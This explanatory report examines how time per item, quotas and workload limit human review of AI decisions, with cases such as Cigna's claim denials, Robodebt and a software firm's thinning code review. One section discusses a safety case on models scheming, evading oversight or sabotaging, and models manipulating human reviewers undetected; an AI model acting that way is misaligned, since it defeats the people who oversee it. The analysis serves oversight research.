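# Time per item, quotas and workload in human review of AI decisions

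## Why does time per item decide whether human review is a safeguard?

In human review of AI decisions, an AI system proposes or makes a decision and a person then approves, corrects or rejects it. Welfare offices, hospitals, recruiters and lenders use versions of it, as do companies whose AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) must ask permission before a risky action. The hope is that the person will catch the system's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene when necessary.

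The most important word in that definition is "evaluates". Someone who clicks "approve" on every case has the power to intervene but never uses it, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself improve outcomes. To evaluate a decision, a reviewer has to open the file, read it and compare it with the system's answer. The time per item, meaning the working time available or spent for one decision under review, therefore limits what the review can achieve. A good check is impossible without enough time, though having enough doesn't guarantee one.

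### Errors that get through

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 2% of them are wrong. That gives 200 wrong items and 9,800 correct ones. The catch rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer stops or corrects. With N decisions, a share p of them wrong and a catch rate c, the number of errors that get through is

$$E = N \times p \times (1 - c)$$

| Catch rate | Errors stopped | Errors that get through | Reduction in errors |
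|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 40 | fivefold |
| 20% | 40 | 160 | 1.25-fold |
| 0% | 0 | 200 | none |

Engineers would describe the same reviewer by a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task. For a reviewer facing a wrong item, this is one minus the catch rate, or 0.2, 0.8 and 1 in the three rows. Reliability credit is the amount by which safety analysts reduce their estimate of risk because a person checks the output. An analyst who assumes a catch rate of 80% divides the expected number of errors by five. If the reviewers catch only 20%, four times as many errors get through as the analyst predicted.

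The three rows can look much the same from the outside, with the same staff, the same procedure and a reviewer's name on every item. But in the bottom row the reviewer may be rubber-stamping, which means approving items without an examination that could have changed the decision. Because the system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who agrees with everything is also right 98% of the time. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and never stops a correct item is right 99.6% of the time. A manager who looks only at how often final decisions are correct will have trouble telling these two reviewers apart.

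The catch rate needs to be read alongside the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly stops. A reviewer who rejects one item in five at random has a catch rate of 20%, stopping 40 wrong items, but also stops 1,960 correct ones. The middle row of the table could describe this reviewer or a weak but real check, and only the false alarm rate distinguishes them.

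### Staffing and quotas set the time

Time per item is the total hours reviewers work divided by the number of items they have to decide. In an illustrative case, five reviewers on 40-hour weeks must decide 10,000 items in one week. They have 200 hours between them, or 72 seconds per item. That figure follows from the headcount and the volume, even if nobody in the organisation chose it.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, has the same relation as a condition on whole institutions:

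$$V \times L \le C$$

The reviewer time an institution needs in a given period is the number of outputs that need review multiplied by the time each one takes at the depth the institution requires. Suppose five reviewers have 200 hours between them to review 10,000 decisions, and a proper check takes five minutes. The decisions would need about 833 hours, or 21 reviewers. The five reviewers can either leave most decisions unread or read them all at a fraction of the required depth.

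*Flow-by-Flow* further argues that hiring, training and better tools raise C slowly, while AI can raise V quickly, and that oversight becomes nominal once the condition fails persistently. Unlike the inequality itself, the claim that oversight becomes nominal needs evidence, because reviewers short of time could instead fall behind, leaving a visible backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* cites patent examiners, who searched less and granted more after promotions cut their hours per application. This is suggestive, but one profession is limited evidence for a general law. Treating L as a single number is also a simplification, since the catch rate presumably rises gradually with time, and how much time is "enough" depends on the catch rate required.

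Employers usually manage time per item through throughput, the number of items one reviewer decides in a given period. A quota is the throughput an employer expects a reviewer to reach, and a throughput cap is the maximum a rule allows. A quota of 50 items an hour leaves an average of 72 seconds per item, so whoever sets the quota also sets the time per item, even if they never calculate it.

Raising a quota also reduces effective review time, when the reviewer is examining the evidence, by a larger proportion than it reduces total time per item. This is because part of each item goes on overhead such as loading the case and filling in the form. If the overhead is 20 seconds, a reviewer handling 50 items an hour has 72 seconds per item and 52 for the evidence. At 100 items an hour, the reviewer has 36 seconds per item and 16 for the evidence, so doubling the quota cuts effective review time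 by more than two thirds.

In Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, performance targets seem to have undermined human review. The system compared tax-office income data with what claimants had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to EDPS, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, because staff had the power and understanding to override the system but management had directed them to prioritize volume. A simpler explanation is that the targets left staff no time to check the notices. EDPS gives no figure for minutes per notice, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right, and both may be.

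Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call this problem oversight saturation when it involves AI agents. The agents act faster than their overseers can follow, and scrutiny declines long before anything visibly fails. The report recommends that an organisation set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation must slow the agents down or pause the less important ones, which lowers V per period, or add reviewers, which raises C. The report also recommends sending low-risk, reversible actions to automated checks and giving reviewers better tools for searching agents' logs, which is a legitimate way to lower L. It does not recommend telling reviewers to read faster. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models build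 and test, has a blunter rule that an action doesn't belong in a reviewer's queue at all if the window for a decision is shorter than a competent reviewer needs.

### How engineers put a number on human failure

Human reliability analysis is the established engineering practice of estimating how often people fail at defined tasks, and it developed largely around nuclear power. *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes it as the use of qualitative and quantitative methods to assess the human contribution to risk. The founding text is Sandia National Lab's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, by Swain and Guttmann, which set out a way to identify and quantify potential human error in plant tasks. The order of work has stayed fairly stable. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022),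 the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors, expects an operator to begin by identifying the human actions on which safety depends. Analysts then break each action into steps and ask how each step could go wrong and which conditions (workload, training, staffing, the layout of a screen) make that more or less likely. They assign a human error probability only after this, and then use it in the fault analysis.

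The corresponding American method is the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2022. It splits a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. For someone reviewing an AI decision, these steps are noticing that a figure looks off, working out what that implies, deciding to reject the item, rejecting it, and perhaps informing a second team. Failure at any step lets the wrong item through. Analysts compare the distributions of time available and time required to get the probability of running out of time. They also treat time pressure as one of the factors that can make the mental steps less reliable. ONR is stricter and allows a safety case to claim an operator's action only if sufficient time is available.

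There are good reasons not to take a reviewer's error probability from existing methods for estimating human error. Frazer Nash's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a study for ONR, found that operators of nuclear plants typically base their claims on methods older than computer interfaces, and that earlier work had shown such methods can perform poorly for people working at screens. Nearly all AI review happens at screens. ONR also advises caution about taking error probabilities from operating experience alone, because people under-report failures. This problem is severe in review of AI output, because a wrong item that the reviewer misses leaves the same record as a correct one. Reid and colleagues and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* both recommend measuring the catch rate directly with seeded errors, which are wrong items with known answers that the organisation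 plants in the queue.

### A disputed credit: DeepMind's safety case

AI developers can also take credit for reliability without quantifying it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a working awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

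DeepMind argued that a model would need so much stealth to be dangerous because of human oversight. Its reasoning was that oversight of human employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company, and that a model under comparable oversight would face the same obstacle. If the reviewers were removed, or given ten times more than they could read, a much less stealthy model might be dangerous.

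Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months reviewing the argument and rejected its reliance on oversight. They objected that the case never describes the oversight in operational terms, such as who reviews, with what authority, and how quickly they can step in. They also found that the human baseline was asserted without being demonstrated. In 2012, an erroneous software deployment that involved no covert skill cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million by sending over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes.

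They also object that AI systems may generate more output than people can realistically review, and that review capacity is unlikely to keep pace while commercial incentives favour lighter checks. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses the same problem as an inequality, and here the objection is aimed at a frontier developer. Their last objection is that human reviewers fail in predictable ways, including automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's own output. On manipulation, they could cite DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

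Barrett and colleagues do not claim that severe harm will occur, only that DeepMind has not justified the credit it claims in its safety case. They did not measure catch rates or review times, so "may exceed" and "unlikely to grow" are judgements, though plausible ones. DeepMind had already listed some of the same weaknesses, including that large volumes of AI-written code might leave AI systems under weaker oversight than people. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with the company and could not establish whether the case had supported a deployment decision or was a research exercise. They held it to the stricter standard of a deployment decision. Even so, I think they are right that nobody can check whether the oversight a safety case relies on is possible unless the case states how much output each reviewer handles.

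### Time pressure and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to lean on the machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. Barrett and colleagues list it separately from time pressure, and either can ruin a review on its own. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with scores suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. EDPS mentions no time limit, so the wrong suggestions seem to have been enough to cause the drop. A reviewer who distrusts the machine completely but has ten seconds for a forty-page file would also miss an error on a page they had no time to open.

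The remedies also differ, and they can conflict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. This is a sensible defence against automation bias, but it lengthens every item, so under a fixed quota it makes the shortage of time worse. Extra minutes, in turn, may do little for a reviewer who has already accepted the answer on the screen. Time-critical settings can also make automation bias worse, according to work by Cummings (2017), much of it on aviation, cited by EDPS.

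A low catch rate alone therefore doesn't identify the cause. To help find it, at least for cases drawn from past activity, Reid and colleagues suggest establishing the right answers with ample time and resources, then measuring what reviewers catch under their normal load. The comparison would be more precise if the same reviewers checked the same seeded errors both with and without time limits. A much higher catch rate without limits would mean that lack of time caused many of the misses, but if the rate barely changes, a looser quota won't fix the review.

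## How long do people spend on AI decisions today, and do any rules set a minimum?

The best-known figures for how long people spend checking automated decisions come from internal records, anonymous interviews and lawsuits rather than published measurements. The organisations involved usually dispute these figures, and they often disagree as much about what the reviewer was supposed to check as about how long the check took.

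### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a health insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before refusing to pay it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

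Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it accepts them. When a bill pairs a test with an illness that isn't on the list, the system flags the claim and sends it to a doctor for sign-off. This is a simple lookup that needs no trained model, but the doctor still has to confirm or reject a proposed answer, like someone reviewing an AI system's output. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty claims, or 0.2 seconds each.

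The number of denials is better documented than the time spent on each. Cigna sends its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they have cleared, and ProPublica saw a spreadsheet of these counts. ProPublica attributes the 1.2-second average to company documents but does not explain how Cigna recorded the time. The counts alone still put an upper limit on the time per claim. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked 40 hours a week and done nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds per claim, or fifteen at 60 hours a week. Even if the 1.2-second average is badly wrong, she had far too little time per claim to read medical records.

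ProPublica also explained why the reviews were so short. Former executives said an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and then reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid for cheap tests. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denied claim, less than a conventional review would have cost, so the denials made financial sense only with almost no review. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. At an illustrative five minutes per claim, the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

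No one knows how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most errors would never have been discovered. In one known error, Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor presumably spent more than 1.2 seconds on the case and still got it wrong, so more time would not have prevented every wrong denial.

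### What Cigna disputes

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". A spokesperson told Becker's that PxDx was a simple tool to speed up payments to physicians (*Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*). In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Cigna gives its fullest defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give another. It also argues that the figure would not help the plaintiffs even if it were correct, because its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could rely on policies that already reflected the medical evidence.

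On this view, a PxDx claim needs very little time because there is very little to check. That is fair for some claims, since a doctor can see that a bill carries the wrong code without reading the patient's full history. But the computer has already compared the code with the list, and a doctor who repeats the comparison will nearly always get the same result. A doctor could add something where the list is a poor guide to the particular patient, but finding those errors would require information that former employees say the screen did not show. If they are right, looking at the same screen for longer would have done little good.

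The lawsuit, Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, is a proposed class action in a federal court in California. On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the policyholders' claim for the denied benefits but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he did so in view of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The surviving case therefore depends on whether Cigna's doctors did what it promised, not on any rule about how long a review must take.

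The court has yet to decide how long the doctors spent. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12 removed one plaintiff and left two. Twelve days later, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked to move the first brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action to October 29, 2026, and the last reply to March 2027. Cigna had already produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may well include the evidence about time, and the lawyers were sharing Cigna's witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut.

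### Lavender, Polish employment offices and coding agents

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for the military to target, according to anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The figure is the officers' recollection, and no log or timing study supports it. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

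Like Cigna, the military disputed the description of the system but gave no time figure of its own. If the officers' account is accurate, the review was a real check for one kind of error, since 20 seconds is enough to establish that a voice or face belongs to a woman when the system has marked a man, though not whether the man is a militant. The share of errors caught would depend almost entirely on which errors the system made.

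The EDPS gives no time figure in its account of Australia's Robodebt scheme. It also describes a profiling system that Poland's public employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could override the classification, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on overrides, and managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited them. Because these obstacles occurred together, it is impossible to say how much a lighter workload would have helped.

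Coding agents leave better records, but these cover approvals rather than time. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve the great majority of its permission requests. This is equally consistent with rubber-stamping and with an agent that mostly asks to do harmless things for a developer who already knows what it is working on. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what users do with the few requests they should refuse, and how long they look at those requests.

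### A company where the load per reviewer doubled

The evidence from software development is much more complete. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before the developer merges it into the shared version. The company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

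Developers reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

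| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The totals fit this. If volume grew 3.1 times and the commented share fell from 39% to 21%, the number of pull requests with written comments grew about 1.7 times, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Careful review seems to have grown with the number of reviewers and barely with demand. A reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add, but it is hard to see why twice as many changes per reviewer would suddenly need no comment.

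Human review became thinner as the total volume of work rose. Excessive trust in AI-written code doesn't seem to be the cause. For the same author in the same month, and adjusting for the size of the change, AI-authored pull requests were as likely as others to receive a human review and drew about 9% more human comments.

He and colleagues used timestamps that include the hours a pull request spends waiting, so they did not measure effective review time. Among pull requests with a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 before volume rose sharply. Across all merged pull requests, delays had eased by then because the company was merging so many without that kind of review.

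### What flat revert rates can and cannot show

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because something broke. Reverts declined slightly as a share of pull requests, though one would expect them to rise if thinner review had let many more faults through. The merge rate also held roughly steady, falling from 91% to 85%. A manager might conclude from these numbers that the lost human review had not been useful.

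As He and colleagues argue, the flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have had to undo code that visibly broke the company's product. He and colleagues also state that the revert rate does not capture undiscovered defects, incidents, or code that has become harder to maintain.

The difficulty is that a revert needs a fault that got past review and also a person who noticed it. With N proposed changes, a share p of them faulty, a catch rate c, and a chance d that someone later notices a fault and undoes the change, the expected number of reverts is

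$$R = N \times p \times (1 - c) \times d$$

The revert rate can stay the same while reviewers catch fewer faults. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. If reviewers catch 40% of the faults, 30 get through, and if colleagues later notice and undo half of those, there are 15 reverts and 15 faults left in the code. If reviewers catch only 20%, 40 get through, and if colleagues, who are now busier, undo only three in eight, there are again 15 reverts, but 25 faults are left.

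The revert rate could also have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or because the developers' AI tools produced fewer faults. The rate alone can't distinguish these benign explanations from the bad one. Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the rate, because this month's reverts of last month's changes are divided by a larger total, even if each change is as likely to fail as before.

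Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They did find that developers opened more fixes in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-authored change, by 5.3 percentage points. Those developers also opened more new features, by 4.8 points, so they may simply have been busier. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison would miss a fault that a different developer fixed or one that surfaced months later.

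The results are limited evidence about other companies because they come from a single company that is keen on AI and did not cap what its developers could spend on the tools. To measure the catch rate, the company would have had to plant errors before and after the mandate, and nothing in the records suggests that it did.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules on human review of automated decisions sets a minimum time.

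| Rule or guidance | What it asks of the review | Names time or workload? | Minimum time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People able to understand, override and stop the system | No | None |
| EU guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | A reviewer with authority who considers all relevant data | No | None |
| EDPS advice | Oversight that improves decisions | Both | None |
| California law on health plans | A licensed clinician decides on medical necessity | Only a maximum for the insurer | None |
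| Arizona law on health insurers | A medical director reviews each denial individually | No | None |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed on oversight. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A regulator could argue that "support" includes time, but the Article doesn't say so. Article 14's only numerical requirement is that, for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts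 on it. It sets no minimum time for these checks.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a human, but guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require that involvement to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This last condition implies a minimum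 review time, but the guidelines don't state one.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Having a lender's employee at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22. Neither ruling set a minimum review time. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote "meaningful human involvement" into its own version of the rule, but didn't set a minimum time either.

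EDPS comes closest to addressing a minimum review time. It advises organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review" and to arrange the work so that reviewers are not overloaded. It gives no number because the time needed varies with the decision. For example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. EDPS states that this advice offers no legal interpretation.

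American states have focused on who makes the decision. California requires a licensed clinician, not a computer, to decide whether care is medically necessary, and since 2025 its law has expressly covered insurers' AI tools. The same statute gives insurers at most five business days to decide an ordinary request, which protects patients from delay but also gives insurers a reason to hurry their reviewers. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgment. That seems to rule out signing fifty denials at once, but a director could still click through them one at a time.

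In these states, a regulator has to judge from the quality of a review whether it was rushed. When ProPublica described PxDx to the Maryland Insurance Administration, officials said doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" its output would find it difficult to comply with a state law requiring objective and flexible review. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, doubted that a review lasting seconds could be the "thorough, fair and objective" investigation his state requires. Both statements are hedged, and an insurer can dispute them, as Cigna has.

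The frameworks that states are adopting for their own agencies have a similar gap. Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are combining inventories of AI systems and impact assessments with human review, according to Spatola's opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). He argues that agencies should also have to evaluate whether the task leaves room for real scrutiny under time pressure, and test whether staff still notice the system's failures after long exposure to it. The proposal is practical because an agency could run such a test before relying on the review.

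The EDPS is right that a single minimum time for all decisions would be a poor rule. Five minutes would be too long for a photograph and far too short for a benefits file. A law could instead require each organisation to set a minimum for each type of decision, justify it with evidence, and keep item-by-item records that an inspector can check, since an average can hide many very short reviews. American regulators have gone further for one narrow and uniform task, the reading of cervical smears, by capping the number of slides a person may examine in a day.

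## How does the chance of catching an error depend on the time spent?

A daily cap on slides protects patients only if reviewers catch more errors when they have longer to look, which they do over part of the range of review times. The benefit of extra time depends on how long the reviewer has already spent. Ten more seconds may be enough for a weak check if the reviewer has only just worked out what a case is about, but may add nothing after five minutes.

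The time-accuracy curve describes this relationship by giving the catch rate as a function of effective review time. Psychologists have measured similar curves in memory and perception experiments for decades. Wayne Wickelgren argued in a 1977 review that experimenters learn more from the whole trade-off between speed and accuracy than from response times alone, because the same person can choose to be quick and careless or slow and careful. Accuracy typically stays at chance for a short while, climbs quickly and then levels off. A formula with that shape is

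$$P(t) = a\left(1 - e^{-(t-d)/\tau}\right) \ \text{ for } t > d, \qquad P(t) = 0 \ \text{ for } t \le d$$

The dead time, d, is how long the reviewer looks at the evidence before any of it could change the answer, for example while working out what the system decided and which page is relevant. It doesn't include loading the file, which effective review time already excludes. The ceiling, a, is the catch rate with unlimited time. The time constant, τ, determines how quickly the catch rate rises toward the ceiling. The catch rate reaches 63% of the ceiling one τ after the dead time ends, and 95% after three τ.

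As an example, a reviewer might have a = 0.9, d = 10 seconds and τ = 30 seconds. These values only illustrate the arithmetic and do not come from an experiment.

| Effective review time | Catch rate | Gain per extra second since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0% | |
| 15 s | 14% | 2.8 points |
| 30 s | 44% | 2.0 points |
| 60 s | 73% | 1.0 point |
| 120 s | 88% | 0.2 points |

The second minute adds about 15 points, only slightly more than the first five seconds after the dead time. Quotas are therefore riskier than they look. When a quota doubles from 50 to 100 items an hour and overhead stays at 20 seconds per item, the time left for the evidence drops from 52 seconds to 16. On the curve, this lowers the catch rate from 68% to 16%, largely because ten of the 16 seconds are dead time.

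### Why searching produces this shape

Industrial engineers have a simple derivation of the exponential. Kee (2017), in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models*, traces it to work by Krendel and Wodinsky in 1960. An inspector looks for a single fault, and the eyes jump from spot to spot. Each glimpse takes T seconds and has a probability p of finding the fault. The chance of missing it in every one of n glimpses is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and in t seconds there is room for t/T glimpses. The chance of having found it by then is

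$$F(t) = 1 - (1-p)^{t/T} = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

The time constant τ is 1/λ. If a glimpse takes 0.3 seconds and has a 1% chance of finding the fault, τ is about 30 seconds, as in the illustrative curve. In a later version, by Morawski and colleagues in 1980, the chance per glimpse depends on the fraction of the search area the eye takes in. A sheet of glass twice as large then takes twice as long to search to the same standard, and a file twice as long presumably would too.

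The derivation assumes that the inspector has no memory and is as likely to look at the same spot again as at a new one. Few people search that inefficiently. An inspector who checked 100 spots in order, at 0.3 seconds each, would be certain to find the fault within 30 seconds, while a random searcher would find it in that time only 63% of the time. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats the random model as a lower bound on performance and the orderly one as an upper bound. Real inspectors probably fall in between. *A variable-memory model of visual search*, a 1984 paper by Arani and colleagues, describes a person who tries to search in order but partly forgets where they have looked. According to the paper, the random and orderly models both reproduce search times well but don't fully match recorded eye movements, so a good fit to the curve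 is weak evidence about how people search.

Colin Drury, an industrial engineer at Buffalo, applied the curve to factory inspection. In *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973), he described seven studies in which speed affected accuracy in much the same way whatever the product. An inspector of sheet glass must both find a mark and judge whether it is bad enough to reject. For *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975), Drury therefore ran one experiment on locating known faults and another on judging whether a small dot was above or below the standard, then combined the results to predict how inspectors would perform in the factory.

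The largest test of this two-part model comes from airport security. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger had 416 working screeners judge 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. They fitted a curve to each screener's response times for the bombs they found, and on average it accounted for 82% of the variation. The fit is encouraging, but the test was not a demanding one, since cumulative response times always rise smoothly and many other smooth curves would fit them fairly well. For security reasons, the researchers also multiplied all detection scores by a secret constant, so outsiders can't work out the true ceiling on detection.

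### Why the curve levels off

Ghylin and colleagues distinguish a lack of time from a lack of information. More time helps the reviewer while the curve is rising. Once it flattens, the reviewer lacks information, either because the evidence doesn't reveal the error or because the reviewer can't recognise it.

An experiment on chest X-rays shows how the chance of catching an error levels off as time increases. In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) showed four observers images from 40 patients with obvious cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people, for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or as long as the observers liked. With unlimited time and a false alarm rate of 20%, the observers caught 98% of the obvious cancers but only 74% of the subtle ones. In *Detection or decision errors?*, another study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, eye tracking showed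 that readers had looked directly at most of the nodules. This suggests that many failures were errors of judgement, which extra seconds of searching would not fix.

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer's chance of catching an error depends heavily on what the screen shows. If Cigna's doctors had no patient records in front of them, they had almost no chance of catching any error that only the records would reveal.

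The flat part may also explain why some experiments find no effect of time. In *The effects of pacing on complex decision-making inspection performance*, twelve people learned to sort a simulated product into four quality grades and then worked at six paces. Their accuracy held up despite large changes in the time allowed. Perhaps even the fastest pace gave them enough time to come close to their best accuracy, though with only twelve people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

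*The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic* (Pew, 1969) offers an alternative to the exponential curve. It found across a wide variety of tasks that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rose in a straight line with response time. On this line, accuracy approaches 100% as time increases, with no lower ceiling. That is plausible for quick choices with clear evidence, but for benefit claims or insurance denials it would make slow reviews look better than they are. Fitted to the same data, the two curves could give similar catch rates in the middle of the time range but quite different ones at its ends. The difference at the short end matters most, because safety is usually the most pressing question for very short reviews.

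Employers can also change the curve itself. Ghylin and colleagues compared 82 screeners who had completed an average of 88 training sessions with 334 who had not. The trained group detected more bombs and found them in 5.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the others. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* uses the distinction between changing the curve and moving along it to explain why factories sometimes get faster and better at once, although an individual who hurries usually gets worse. Better tools or training can lower τ or raise a, whereas a higher quota only moves the reviewer down the existing curve.

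### Weaker judgement or a lean towards approval

The curve doesn't include false alarms, so a falling catch rate could mean that the reviewer has become worse at telling wrong items from correct ones, or only that the reviewer has become more willing to approve items.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two changes. It assumes that every item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it looks. Wrong items look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer stops any item whose suspiciousness passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, give the usual formula:

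$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A reviewer who can't tell the groups apart has a d′ of zero. The threshold can move without any change in d′. An illustrative reviewer could change in three ways:

| Reviewer | d′ | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 2 | 76% | 10% |
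| Sees less, same threshold | 1 | 39% | 10% |
| Sees as much, approves more readily | 2 | 39% | 1% |
| Sees less and approves more readily | 1 | 10% | 1% |

The two middle reviewers miss the same share of errors. The one who is less able to tell errors from correct items needs more time or better evidence. The other could catch more errors right away by being stricter, but would also stop more correct items.

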